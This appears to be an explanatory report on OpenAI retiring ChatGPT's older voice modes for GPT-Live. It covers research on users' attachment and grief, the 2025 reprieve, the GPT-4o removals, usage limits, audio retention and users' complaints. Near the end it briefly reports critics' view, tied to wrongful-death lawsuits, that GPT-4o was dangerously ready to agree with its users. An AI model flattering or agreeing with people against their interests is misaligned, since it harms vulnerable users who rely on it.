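*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika, an AI companion app, for three weeks with people who played word games. OpenAI's trial had no such comparison. The study examined whether seeing the chatbot as humanlike explains its effects on people's social lives, and whether lonely people are more likely to see it that way. If seeing a chatbot as humanlike does explain these effects, GPT-Live's pauses and "mhmm"s deserve separate testing.

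GPT-Live could also increase emotional reliance if it draws people who are already isolated into much longer conversations, even if it is no riskier per minute of use. In OpenAI's research, heavy use is the factor most consistently associated with emotional conversations and worse outcomes. OpenAI could check for this effect by comparing changes in usage among people who were already heavy users before July.

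### Removing a voice that people are attached to

People who depend on Standard may be distressed to lose it, but removing it will not necessarily make them less dependent. On 11 December they will move to a voice that OpenAI designed to feel more like a person. They may grieve for the old voice and then become more attached to the new one, or they may dislike GPT-Live and turn to friends, another chatbot or nobody.

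A survey provides direct, though limited, evidence that ChatGPT users care about such changes. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues asked users of Advanced whether they would be upset if ChatGPT's voice changed significantly. The survey as a whole received 4,076 responses. Both heavy users and a random sample appeared sensitive to changes in voice or personality, heavy users slightly more so. But people chose whether to answer, and they were predicting how they would feel. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced had started out on phones.

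The best evidence on how users react to an actual change comes from Replika, whose developer temporarily removed erotic role-play in 2023. Many users no longer recognised their companions. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes research that compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The share of posts expressing fear, sadness, disgust or anger rose and stayed higher for nearly a month. In a survey soon after the change, users who felt that their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health.

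That last result suggests that much will depend on whether people recognise the voice they knew. Some users may hear the same preset voice in Live as their old companion with better timing, while others may not recognise it despite the familiar name.

Replika is also a more extreme case than ChatGPT. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares a change to Replika with OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as if they had completely lost a companion. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. When the same researchers asked Replika users about losing various things, users expected to mourn their AI companion more than a voice assistant, a car or a favourite app, though they did not expect to be noticeably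 more disappointed. A pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more.

The distinction between mourning and disappointment is useful in ChatGPT's case because many users of the older voice modes probably think of them as tools. Someone who loses a convenient way to hear long answers while cooking has a reasonable complaint but is not grieving. Reddit posts cannot show how many people are in each group, since people who feel strongly are more likely to post.

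There is little research on cases like this one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, notes that earlier work had mostly examined companion apps and robots that shut down completely. Much less is known about removing one model from a general service that continues to operate. Removing a voice mode while keeping the preset voices is an even narrower case. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, presents its findings as exploratory. It separates studies of people who might be vulnerable to a loss from studies of people who have experienced one.

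*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on AI in mental health, says that distress after losing a source of support may be an ordinary reaction for most people rather than a disorder. It warns of more extreme risks in rare cases, such as when someone has a delusional attachment to the system.

### Making the loss easier

How a company handles a withdrawal may affect how people take it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in five Reddit communities, found that users' experiences varied with who started the change, how final it seemed and how human they considered the companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research on the GPT-4o protests that found keeping a choice was important to how users judged the transition.

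*"Death" of a Chatbot* and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) both argue for planning such endings in advance. *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends a clear ending and support that directs people towards human contact, and reports that no major platform had deliberately designed for this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* observes that companies face few expectations to offer continuity plans or help with a transition. These proposals concern AI companions, and most people who ask ChatGPT routine questions, such as about the weather, would find a farewell process out of place, so OpenAI could offer one only to people who want help with the change.

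A notice period also helps. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese social network Weibo about an AI agent's shutdown, describes the time between announcement and closure as a chance to save information, discuss substitutes and plan a move. Until the cut-off, ChatGPT users can try the same preset voice in Live and still switch back to Standard. Some may also turn to another service to try to rebuild what they had, as Replika users did after that app changed.

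## What changes on 11 December and what stays

People who already use Live will lose only the option to switch back, and everyone else will move to Live automatically. In early December, OpenAI still gave 11 December as the date in its help article on voice.

Old voice chats will stay in users' history, and users can continue them by typing or talking. From 11 December, GPT-Live will answer anything they say aloud, 日本時事新聞 reported. A text model will still answer typed messages, and users can listen to its answers with Read Aloud, a separate feature that OpenAI is keeping.

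### Live video and screen sharing

In the iPhone and Android apps, eligible subscribers can show ChatGPT live video from the camera or share their screen, but only in Advanced. OpenAI said in July that it was working to bring both functions to GPT-Live soon. It still has no date for this, so both will remain available in Advanced.

To use the camera, a subscriber currently selects Advanced in the settings, starts a call and taps the camera button. The first step is about to disappear, and OpenAI has not explained what will replace it. It could put the camera button in Live and switch to Advanced when someone taps it. The voice and answer quality might then change mid-conversation, since Advanced apparently still uses a much older model. KBY Technologies advised people who depend on these functions to test them before and after the cut-off.

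GPT-Live accepts still images. Someone fixing a bicycle could send a photograph of the gears, ask about it aloud and send another after each adjustment. Photographs work well for a label or an error message, but not for a fault that appears only when the wheel turns.

People who prefer Advanced might be able to keep using it by starting a video call and ignoring the camera. However, video has its own usage limits, and OpenAI plans to move video to GPT-Live eventually.

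### Custom GPTs and later dates for some organisations

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose, with instructions, reference files and connections to other services. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) reported that these GPTs would lose Advanced voice mode on 11 December, and that some corporate customers would switch later, including those covered by FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

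OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December, the same day as Advanced, according to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Most people will therefore lose voice in their custom GPTs because the GPTs will no longer open.

The sources differ on the later date. In late October, OpenAI gave 11 February 2027 for FedRAMP workspaces and organisations with an approved deferral. On 30 November, 日本時事新聞 gave 28 February, based on OpenAI's migration guide. OpenAI may have extended the deadline in between, so administrators should go by the notice for their own workspace.

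Both February dates apply to custom GPTs, not to ChatGPT's voice modes in general. OpenAI's help article on voice gives 11 December as the retirement date for Standard and Advanced and lists no exception for business or government customers. The delay InternetUA reported therefore probably applies only to voice inside custom GPTs that remain open.

OpenAI wants creators to turn their GPTs into plugins, which Live can use. The instructions, reference files and connected apps carry over, but creators have to rebuild any "custom actions" (connections they built themselves to outside services), which may mean setting up a server. A new plugin is private until its creator shares it, and users cannot convert someone else's GPT.

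In *Concern*, posted on OpenAI's community forum during the 2025 attempt to remove Standard, a user described connecting custom GPTs to services such as the accounting program Xero. They preferred voice partly because it was safer while driving, and wrote that custom actions did not work in Advanced at all. If that is still true, on 11 December someone with a similar setup will lose both their custom GPT and the only voice mode that works with it.

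A rebuilt plugin would restore only part of this. When an action needs approval, the user has to tap a button on the screen, because Live does not accept spoken approval. A driver might be able to ask which invoices are overdue, but might have to park to approve sending a reminder.

### How long people can talk

Live's limits depend on the plan. OpenAI counts the time over a rolling 24 hours.

| Plan | Voice model | Time in any 24 hours |
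|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | Limited, with no published figure |
| Go | GPT-Live-1.1 Quip | 3 hours |
| Plus | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours |
| Pro, $100 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours |
| Pro, $200 a month | GPT-Live-1.1 | Unlimited, subject to checks for abuse |
| Business Standard | GPT-Live-1.1 | 3 hours, then 1.25 credits a minute |
| Business Premium | GPT-Live-1.1 | 15 hours, then 1.25 credits a minute |

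A Plus subscriber who talks from seven until ten in the evening has to wait until seven the next evening for any more voice time. Until 9 September, Plus and Pro subscribers who reached their limit could continue with the smaller voice model, but now they have to type or wait.

Live's three-hour limit may give Plus subscribers less time than they had before. When OpenAI tried to retire Standard in 2025, it offered them "near-unlimited" use of Advanced and gave free users "hours each day", according to a copy of its announcement on Devicebase. OpenAI's current help article gives a limit in hours only for Live, so it is unclear whether Advanced still has the more generous limit. A lower limit would mainly affect people who keep ChatGPT on while they work or use it for company through the day.

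Blake reported in *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* that an earlier version of ChatGPT's voice feature also gave free users a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with a daily limit.

Business customers now get more voice time than in July, when OpenAI included one hour and charged 5 credits for each further minute. Someone who talked for four hours in a day would have used 900 credits then, compared with 75 on Business Standard now. Enterprise customers with usage-based pricing in dollars pay $0.05 a minute.

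### Voices, text and personal settings

Live keeps the nine long-standing preset voices and adds others, including two Brazilian voices, Viola and Rio, and an English voice, Bubbie. Changing voice during a conversation starts a new call in the same chat.

Phone users tap a button to show captions in Advanced, while in Live the replies appear in the chat as ChatGPT speaks. But OpenAI warns that voice transcripts may not exactly match what either side said, particularly when people talk over ChatGPT. In Standard, the spoken and written answers should match, which helps someone who hears a recipe in the kitchen and later checks the quantities in the chat.

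ChatGPT's preset personalities, which change its writing style, do not currently apply to Live. Users can ask for a different tone or pace during a call, but they cannot set an exact speed. Someone who wants short, dry answers may have to ask for them in every new conversation.

Unlike custom GPTs, Live can use ChatGPT's memory. Someone who used a custom GPT to start each conversation afresh may find that Live brings up remembered details. Live cannot search the Library, where ChatGPT keeps a user's saved files, or add files from it, though users may still be able to attach files to the chat themselves. OpenAI's help article does not give the equivalent rules for Standard and Advanced, so some people who switch may already have had the restrictions on personalities and Library files.

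People who choose Standard because they like to think aloud can start a Live call with an instruction such as "Wait until I ask you to respond." OpenAI suggests this wording but warns that long pauses or background speech may still trigger a reply. It also recommends headphones and, on an iPhone, the Voice Isolation setting. Families who talk to ChatGPT together have fewer options, because OpenAI designed Live mainly for one person at a time.

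### What happens to recordings

People who use Standard will have less privacy when they move to Live. In Standard, OpenAI deletes the user's audio after transcribing it, even if the transcription fails, unless the user has chosen to share recordings for training. In Live, OpenAI stores audio clips with the chat transcript and keeps the clips for 30 days.

The text of a Standard conversation also stays in the chat history, so OpenAI has the user's words in either mode. A recording can reveal more, such as how upset someone sounded or who else was in the room, and other people may recognise the voice. Someone who gained access to a user's stored data could learn more from a month of clips than from the same month of transcripts.

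People who use Advanced will see little change, since OpenAI already keeps their audio for 30 days. It keeps clips from Advanced's live video for the same period.

Deleting a chat does not guarantee that its audio will be deleted any sooner. If someone talks to Live on 11 December and deletes the chat ten days later, the ordinary 30-day limit on keeping the clips ends on 10 January, but OpenAI's 30-day deadline for acting on the deletion request is 20 January. OpenAI may act on the request sooner, but it may also keep the clips longer for security, safety or legal reasons. Archiving a chat only removes it from the sidebar.

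OpenAI does not train its models on audio from either mode unless the user chooses to share it. Free, Plus and Pro users can do this with the "Include your audio recordings" option under Settings > Data controls. OpenAI staff may review shared clips. A user who later stops sharing cannot withdraw clips that OpenAI has already separated from their account. A different setting, "Improve the model for everyone", covers transcripts. If it is on, OpenAI may train on them, depending on the plan, even when the user has not shared the audio.

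### What can replace Standard

The closest replacement for Standard inside ChatGPT is to use Dictation for the question and Read Aloud for the answer. This follows the same three steps, so the user gets the full written answer instead of GPT-Live's version of it. They can also correct a misheard word before sending the question, which Standard does not allow.

Dictation has recently become better suited to talking through a long problem. On 18 November, OpenAI began rolling out a version that shows the words as the user speaks, and it removed the ten-minute limit on each recording, according to 日本時事新聞. Users can pause as often as they like without a voice interrupting them.

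This method does not allow a continuous spoken conversation. For each exchange, the user has to start dictation, send the text and then start Read Aloud, so 20 exchanges take at least 60 taps, which is tedious at a desk and unsafe while driving. It is also a poor substitute for people who use Standard because they have difficulty with a screen or keyboard. OpenAI is keeping Read Aloud but has not promised that each preset voice will keep sounding as it does in Standard.

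A programmer could instead build a cascaded system with OpenAI's API, much as Artificial Analysis did for its 2024 test of spoken reasoning. The programmer can choose the text model, have its answers read out word for word and set how long the system waits before replying, such as three seconds for someone who speaks slowly.

But the result would be a separate product, without the user's ChatGPT history or memory unless they copied it across. The programmer would also have to handle interruptions, background noise and lost connections. According to OpenAI, voice apps tend to fail in long conversations, during silences and when they use tools. Recreating a favourite voice would be harder still, because OpenAI offers custom voices only to eligible customers.

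The API also costs extra on top of a ChatGPT subscription. In October, OpenAI began offering promotional API credits to eligible Pro and Business subscribers, which could pay for some experiments, but a Plus subscriber would normally have to pay for each use.

OpenAI lets developers connect GPT-Live-1 to their own text systems. This would make conversation quicker than with a cascaded system, but it wouldn't bring back Standard's way of answering, because GPT-Live would still paraphrase the text.

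## The 2025 attempt to remove Standard, and the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI has tried to retire Standard once before. On 7 August 2025, the day it launched the text model GPT-5, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it would remove Standard in 30 days and move everyone to Advanced. TechIssuesToday reported that a notification in the app gave the date as 9 September, 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the experience, the same reason it gave in 2026.

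That day a user started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode*, which had 4,204 signatures by May 2026. Other users wrote to OpenAI's support address, and one posted the reply in *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The reply was from an AI support agent, which called Standard a "trusted companion" but promised only to pass the message on. Another user reported in *Please don't retire standard voice* that OpenAI had told them Advanced would be the only voice option from 9 September.

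On 9 September itself, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced on X that Standard would stay for the time being.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to keep Standard "while we address some feedback from its users about Advanced Voice". It gave no end date or minimum period and did not specify which feedback it meant. It also wrote that it wanted the "transition" to feel right, which implies that Standard would still go eventually. TechRadar pointed out at the time that OpenAI could still replace Standard later.

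Some users drew the same conclusion. One wrote in *Please don't retire standard voice* that people should stop clinging to Standard and press OpenAI for a better Advanced, with deeper answers, more natural pacing and a better memory. The petition *Keep ChatGPT’s Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT*, which had 663 signatures by June 2026, instead asked OpenAI to commit to keeping the mode and its preset voices permanently, a commitment that OpenAI's statement did not include.

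If the December 2026 date holds, Standard's reprieve will have lasted 15 months. OpenAI did improve Advanced in the meantime. On 18 September 2025 it made the version that ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini faster and better, and on 25 November it moved voice into the ordinary chat window, so people could read the conversation as they talked. But the larger change was GPT-Live, a different system. In its November 2026 notice, OpenAI still listed depth of answers and continuity between conversations as things to improve, and both had been on that forum user's list 14 months earlier.

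### The objections of 2025

Many of the complaints were about how Advanced sounded, but they conflicted, so making the voice livelier or calmer would not have satisfied everyone. In *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, one user called it "robotic and detached" and another "overly perky". A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar compared it to a melodramatic stage actor and said that the more it imitated human speech, the less human it seemed.

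For some people, no adjustment would have been enough. The user who started *Standard Voice Is the Gold Standard* thought of the preset voice Arbor as a "sardonic Victorian confidant", and compared the change to replacing the narrator of a favourite audiobook. Advanced also had a voice called Arbor, but this user considered it a different character.

Users also disagreed about speed. TechRadar quoted posts complaining that Advanced rushed, while TechIssuesToday reported complaints that it was often slower than Standard. Agora's later tests found that Advanced responded much faster than Standard, which is hard to reconcile with the second complaint if it was about latency. But the users who called Advanced slower wanted things like cooking instructions and driving directions, and said they kept having to interrupt and repeat themselves. They may have waited longer for a usable answer even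 though Advanced started talking sooner.

The complaints about shallow answers were more consistent. One subscriber in *Advanced voice versus standard voice* asked ChatGPT to tell a friend why the subscriber was awesome. Standard described the subscriber's personality, work and accomplishments, while Advanced replied that it didn't know this person. The subscriber concluded that Advanced lacked Standard's knowledge of them, but a single attempt can't establish that, and Advanced may have misunderstood whom to describe.

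Another user, in *Standard Voice Is the Gold Standard*, fairly described Standard as a hands-free version of Read Aloud. Someone who wants that needs the text model's answer unaltered and may care little about the voice. Another forum thread, *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, opened with a request for a "Plain Mode" in which the new voice would give GPT-5's raw output. OpenAI could have met the objection with such a mode, without keeping Standard. GPT-Live doesn't meet it because it paraphrases what its helper writes.

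### Custom GPTs and disabled users

OpenAI announced in August that Advanced now worked with custom GPTs. Users replied that custom actions failed in Advanced. Both could be true if Advanced could follow a GPT's instructions but could not call outside services. One person in *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users* added that voice gave wrong answers when using a GPT's reference files.

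In the same thread, a user estimated that a home-made replacement built on OpenAI's GPT-realtime would cost about 30 cents a minute. At that price, an hour a day would cost $540 a month, compared with $200 for the Pro subscription at the time. The thread's opening post shares much of its wording with *Concern*, the post about Xero and driving, so one person may have written both. But the number of people who reported the fault hardly matters, because it was specific and easy for OpenAI to check.

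A disabled user who talks to ChatGPT when too weak to type started the petition *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface* on 16 September, a week after Standard's reprieve. Advanced cut this user off when their speech was slow or broken, and its screen showed a glowing orb instead of the text of what they had said. A system that treats silence as the end of a turn would be expected to cut off such speech. Standard also had to detect the end of a turn, so it presumably waited longer. The November 2025 update should have fixed the missing text, but OpenAI did not mention the cut-offs when announcing it.

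Readers of TechIssuesToday raised other cases in the comments. One worried that blind people would have to find and press buttons if hands-free use of Standard ended, and passed on an autistic user's account of panic attacks set off by Advanced. These reports are anonymous and partly second-hand, so they cannot show how common the problems were. The petition about access had only 98 signatures, but a barrier that shuts out a few people completely can matter more than a problem that mildly annoys thousands.

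### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI withdrew the text model GPT-4o on the same day it announced Standard's retirement. It did not withdraw the related, similarly named audio model behind Advanced. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

GPT-4o's users got no notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported that the older models disappeared from each account as GPT-5 arrived, and that old chats reopened in GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice of models, according to TechBriefly (2025). VentureBeat reported that the "autoswitcher", which selects the version of GPT-5 that answers, was broken at launch, so some people were comparing GPT-4o with a worse GPT-5 than OpenAI had intended.

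Users reacted angrily. A Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* got 10,000 upvotes. The poster accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

Around noon in California on 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would come back for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* puts the return at less than 24 hours after the removal, which fits the timing of Altman's promise better than that of the full restoration. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported on 11 August that paying users had GPT-4o again. At first they had to turn on a setting for legacy models, but from 12 August all of them had it by default.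 Free users did not get it back.

Altman wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew GPT-4o. Turley called the failure to keep offering the model, at least for a while, "a miss". He told Heath, in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that people need some predictability when there is a major change.

In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected, including GPT-4o. Wu describes how this became part of the dispute while GPT-4o was still officially available.

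On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. A few months later, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3, a reasoning model. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

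GovTech reported that a petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures by the Tuesday after the retirement. It soon passed 22,000, but OpenAI stood by its decision, according to Gizmochina (2026).

### What the 0.1% counts

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but did not define the total number of users. Fortune (2026) assumed 100 million daily users, which makes 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant weekly users, the figure would be 700,000, based on ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

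The total also seems to include people who could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If, for illustration, 5% of those 100 million daily users were subscribers, the 100,000 would be 2% of the people who had the choice, 20 times the published share. Even subscribers had to switch away from the default to be counted among the 100,000.

A daily figure also undercounts occasional users. If everyone who liked GPT-4o used it only one day a week, 100,000 users a day would be 700,000 different people a week.

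GPT-4o's users were still a small minority on any of these assumptions, but even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is easily enough people to produce a petition with 21,900 signatures. The petition had also been circulating since 2025 and was open to anyone, including free users who had lost the model that August.

### How the removals compare

| | Standard, September 2025 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
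|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 33 days | None | 15 days |
| Users affected | Share unknown | Most users, since it was the default | 0.1% chose it each day |
| Replacement | Advanced, in use since 2024 but with custom actions reportedly failing | GPT-5, new that day and partly broken | GPT-5.2, after two rounds of changes to its personality |
| Outcome | OpenAI backed down on the last day | OpenAI backed down the next day, for paying users | OpenAI went ahead |

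OpenAI explained its decisions mainly by whether the replacement was ready. It kept Standard because of feedback about Advanced. In January 2026 it said it had brought back GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred the model's warmth. It retired GPT-4o once it considered that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had addressed these concerns through stronger creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Many users saw the dispute in a similar way. Wu analysed 61,846 #keep4o posts and found that people's reasons for keeping the model included doubts about whether the replacement was adequate and the value they had found in long use.

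The length of notice seems to have mattered less. Standard's users had a month's warning in 2025 and OpenAI kept the mode, whereas GPT-4o's users had half as long in 2026 and OpenAI retired the model anyway. The number of signatures doesn't predict the outcome any better, since the failed GPT-4o petition had about five times as many as the main petition for Standard.

Another possibility is that people protest mostly because they have lost a choice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examined 1,482 posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Posts about losing a choice were also more likely to use the language of rights. If the loss of choice explains the protests, restoring the option should calm people even when the replacement is no better,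 and OpenAI did restore it twice in 2025. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and the association the study found does not establish what caused the protest.

Two products are too few to show which of these explanations is right. In August 2025 almost everything favoured bringing GPT-4o back, as most users had lost their default model without warning and GPT-5 was malfunctioning. By February 2026 nearly all of these conditions had changed together. OpenAI also had a legal reason to retire GPT-4o by then. Small (2026) reported that the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model, which critics considered dangerously ready to agree with its users. OpenAI did not give the lawsuits as a reason, and the complaints about Standard in 2025 involved nothing comparable.

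The two cases are also connected. OpenAI announced both removals on the same day, and some people fought both. It decided to keep Standard a month after the embarrassment over GPT-4o, which may have made the company more cautious. In August, TechRadar had guessed that Standard might return because GPT-4o had.

Looking only at removals that caused an outcry also makes reversals seem more common than they are. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT alongside GPT-4o in February 2026, and GPT-5.1 in March, and did not restore them.

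OpenAI's reversals gave users about six more months with GPT-4o and 15 more with Standard. The 2025 reprieve for Standard came on the day of the cut-off, so OpenAI could still postpone the retirement, though it had not done so by early December 2026. But GPT-Live has been the default since July and now accounts for nearly all voice use, so Standard's position is closer to GPT-4o's in February 2026 than to its own in September 2025.

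## What users object to, and how far the evidence bears them out

Users began complaining on Reddit and X within a day of the November notice. On 11 November TechRadar called them a "small but vocal" part of ChatGPT's audience, and took its headline from one who wrote, "I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me". Several petitions followed. On 7 December SEXTECHGUIDE, a site about sex and technology, reported in *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026) that they had thousands of signatures in total.

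### How many people have signed

Most of the "thousands" of signatures SEXTECHGUIDE cites probably date from before the notice. It links to *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode*, the August 2025 petition, which already had 4,204 signatures in May 2026.

The main petition against the December cut-off, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), also seems to include signatures from an earlier campaign. Its header image dates from 24 May 2025, the day someone started *Keep ChatGPT’s Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT*, and both link to the same Reddit group. The 2026 petition is probably the older one with a new title and text. If so, its 663 signatures from June 2026 came from people asking OpenAI to make Standard's reprieve permanent. Most would presumably support the new demand too, but they were not reacting to the November notice.

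The two petitions together had 4,867 signatures before OpenAI announced the retirement, though some people may have signed both. A third petition also objects to "new limits", presumably Live's daily time limits. No one has published how many signatures any of the three has gained since 10 November, so the size of the 2026 protest is unknown.

Some of the protesters also campaigned in 2025. One of them, Flame Wilson, told SEXTECHGUIDE that the removal is "truly a huge loss for many people". The main petition's organiser founded the Reddit group r/ChatGPTStandardVoice and says it has more than 1,100 members, but the group existed before the retirement notice.

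These figures cannot show how many people prefer Standard. The 4,867 signatures would equal nearly half of Standard's users if 10,000 people still use it, but less than half of one per cent if a million do. Anyone can sign, including people who never use voice. The posts and petitions do show that some users care enough to campaign twice, and some of their complaints are specific enough to check.

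### The sound of Cove

Anna, a user who spoke to SEXTECHGUIDE, prefers Standard for its "calm, masculine tone", especially in the Cove voice, and finds the pitch of Live's voices distracting. Other users called Standard "warm" and said it had more personality.

Anna is very likely right that Cove has changed, since OpenAI remastered the voice for GPT-Live and SEXTECHGUIDE found that it sounds slightly different in each mode. OpenAI still describes Cove as "composed and direct", the same words the petition uses for the version its supporters want to keep, but that description is so broad that it could fit both versions.

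Part of the difference may be pacing. A voice that leaves half a second between sentences can seem calmer than one that says "mhmm" and answers at once, even at the same pitch. Asking Live to slow down and leave out the listening sounds might help users who are bothered by this, but it won't help those who miss the old voice's pitch or texture.

Whether the new Cove is worse is a matter of taste, and complaints about Cove predate GPT-Live. In *Cove's voice*, an earlier thread on OpenAI's forum, users were already petitioning for the "old version". Some users may miss a version of Cove that disappeared before this retirement.

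Luna, who signed one of the petitions, says Standard's Cove sounds like a late brother and that losing it would feel like "losing him again". This is grief for a person, and it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that Luna depends on ChatGPT. Many people similarly keep a voicemail from a relative who has died, but OpenAI can change or withdraw a preset voice. Only Luna can judge whether Cove in Live still resembles the brother. If it doesn't, better answers and a better memory will not make up for the loss. Someone in this position could record a conversation in Standard before the cut-off, but wouldn't be able to talk with the recording.

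### Shorter or shallower answers

The main petition lists "substantive and detailed responses" among Standard's advantages and mentions research, planning and brainstorming as uses. There is good technical reason to expect a difference, because Standard reads out the text model's whole answer, while GPT-Live paraphrases it or answers without consulting the text model.

The objection is probably wrong for people moving from Advanced, since *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reported that GPT-Live did far better than Advanced on difficult questions. The objection is plausible for people moving from Standard, but it hasn't been tested.

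The model controls OpenAI added to Live in September can improve what the helper writes, but they do not determine how much of it GPT-Live passes on.

Users can check this until 11 December. They could ask both modes how to contest a parking fine, starting a new chat each time and using the same text model if possible, and count the separate pieces of advice in each reply. If Live leaves some out, they could then ask it for everything it has. If the missing advice appears, Live was probably keeping its answer short, and OpenAI could fix much of the problem by changing Live's instructions. If the advice is still missing, the cause is more likely to be the handover between the two models, or the voice model answering questions it should delegate.

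### Poor recall of earlier chats

According to SEXTECHGUIDE, users commonly complain that Live cannot read earlier messages in a chat and remembers little. The first complaint, as a general statement, conflicts with what OpenAI says in a help article, which is that Voice works within a chat and Live can use memory. But Live could still fail to use information it has access to.

GPT-Live's two-model design may make such failures more likely. Suppose a user types a long message about a knee injury, then starts a voice call in the same chat and asks for exercises. The helper has the chat's context, so its answer should allow for the injury when the voice model passes it the question. If the voice model answers by itself with less of the chat available, it might recommend deep squats, and the user would reasonably conclude that Live had not read the message. This is only a possible explanation,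 because OpenAI has not said how much of an old chat the voice model receives.

The complaint is older than GPT-Live. In May 2026, the forum post *I want to add serious feedback about the current ChatGPT Voice/Live experience* described voice as "a separate layer inserted into the conversation". The poster found that after a switch from typing to talking, ChatGPT became less accurate and less personal, and followed earlier instructions less closely. GPT-Live came out two months later, so the post was presumably about Advanced, but the "separate layer" description fits GPT-Live's two-model design rather well.

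The complaint about personal settings is partly true, since preset personalities do not apply to Live. There is less evidence on memory, because the published tests cover only recall within a single call.

A very long voice conversation may also end when it reaches its context limit, and the user then has to type or start Voice again. Errors in the transcript can carry over into later answers. If a user mentions a colleague called Siân and the transcript has "Sean", a later answer that draws on the transcript could use the wrong name.

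### Interruptions of slow or halting speech

The main petition praises Standard for "clear turn-taking without unwanted interruptions". OpenAI designed GPT-Live partly to stop interruptions, and its launch post said that ChatGPT Voice "now waits instead of jumping in" when someone takes a moment to think. But OpenAI's help article lists long pauses among the things that can still cause an interruption.

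The independent evidence gives people who speak slowly some reason to worry. In *InteractionBench*, GPT-Live-1 spoke during 23% of 1.5-second pauses, and a delay in the connection hid many more cases.

At a 23% interruption rate, someone who pauses that long four times in a conversation can expect about one interruption, and someone who does so 40 times can expect about nine. The first person may find Live patient, while the second may feel that it never lets them finish.

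The real rate for halting speech could be higher or lower, because the pauses in that test were artificial, whereas a person who stammers may repeat a sound, stretch a word or stop in the middle of one. GPT-Live may or may not recognise these as signs that the sentence is unfinished. OpenAI's launch post gives no separate results for people who stammer or whose illness makes them speak slowly.

Standard can also cut people off, and the disabled user who petitioned OpenAI about this in 2025 was complaining about Advanced. The petition's claim that Standard is better at letting people finish is unproven without a test of Standard and Live on the same halting speech. OpenAI has not shown that Live is better either.

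### Control over when ChatGPT replies

Some people would dislike Live's timing even if it never interrupted them, because they want to know when it will speak, which the petition calls "predictable turn-taking". Standard replies after a silence, whereas Live might respond to a two-second pause with an answer, a "mhmm" or nothing. This flexibility makes Live less predictable, but also more natural for many people.

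OpenAI's answer is that users can ask Live to wait. Quartz reported that at the launch briefing, OpenAI showed GPT-Live holding back and listening until someone needed it. OpenAI also promised in its launch post that if users ask ChatGPT to stay quiet and listen, "it will". Given the later warning in the help article, the instruction may work most of the time, but someone rehearsing a eulogy can't rely on it.

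The mute button keeps out nearby conversations, but the resulting silence may prompt Live to reply. Users would have much firmer control with a button that they hold down while speaking and release when they want an answer, but the help article does not describe one for Live.

### Companionship, work and accessibility

Users want Standard for different reasons. SEXTECHGUIDE distinguishes people who talk to ChatGPT as a romantic or platonic companion from people who use it for work and find Live's answers too thin. The main petition also cites accessibility. One person can have several of these reasons. In *Concern*, the 2025 forum post about connecting ChatGPT to business software, the user also said that voice "suits the way my brain works".

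The best remedy depends on how a person uses voice chat. A consultant who talks through a client's problem would benefit from fuller answers and might not mind if the Cove voice sounded different. Someone who talks to Cove every evening might care mainly about how it sounds. For a user who tires easily when speaking, the most useful change could be for ChatGPT to always wait until they finish before replying.

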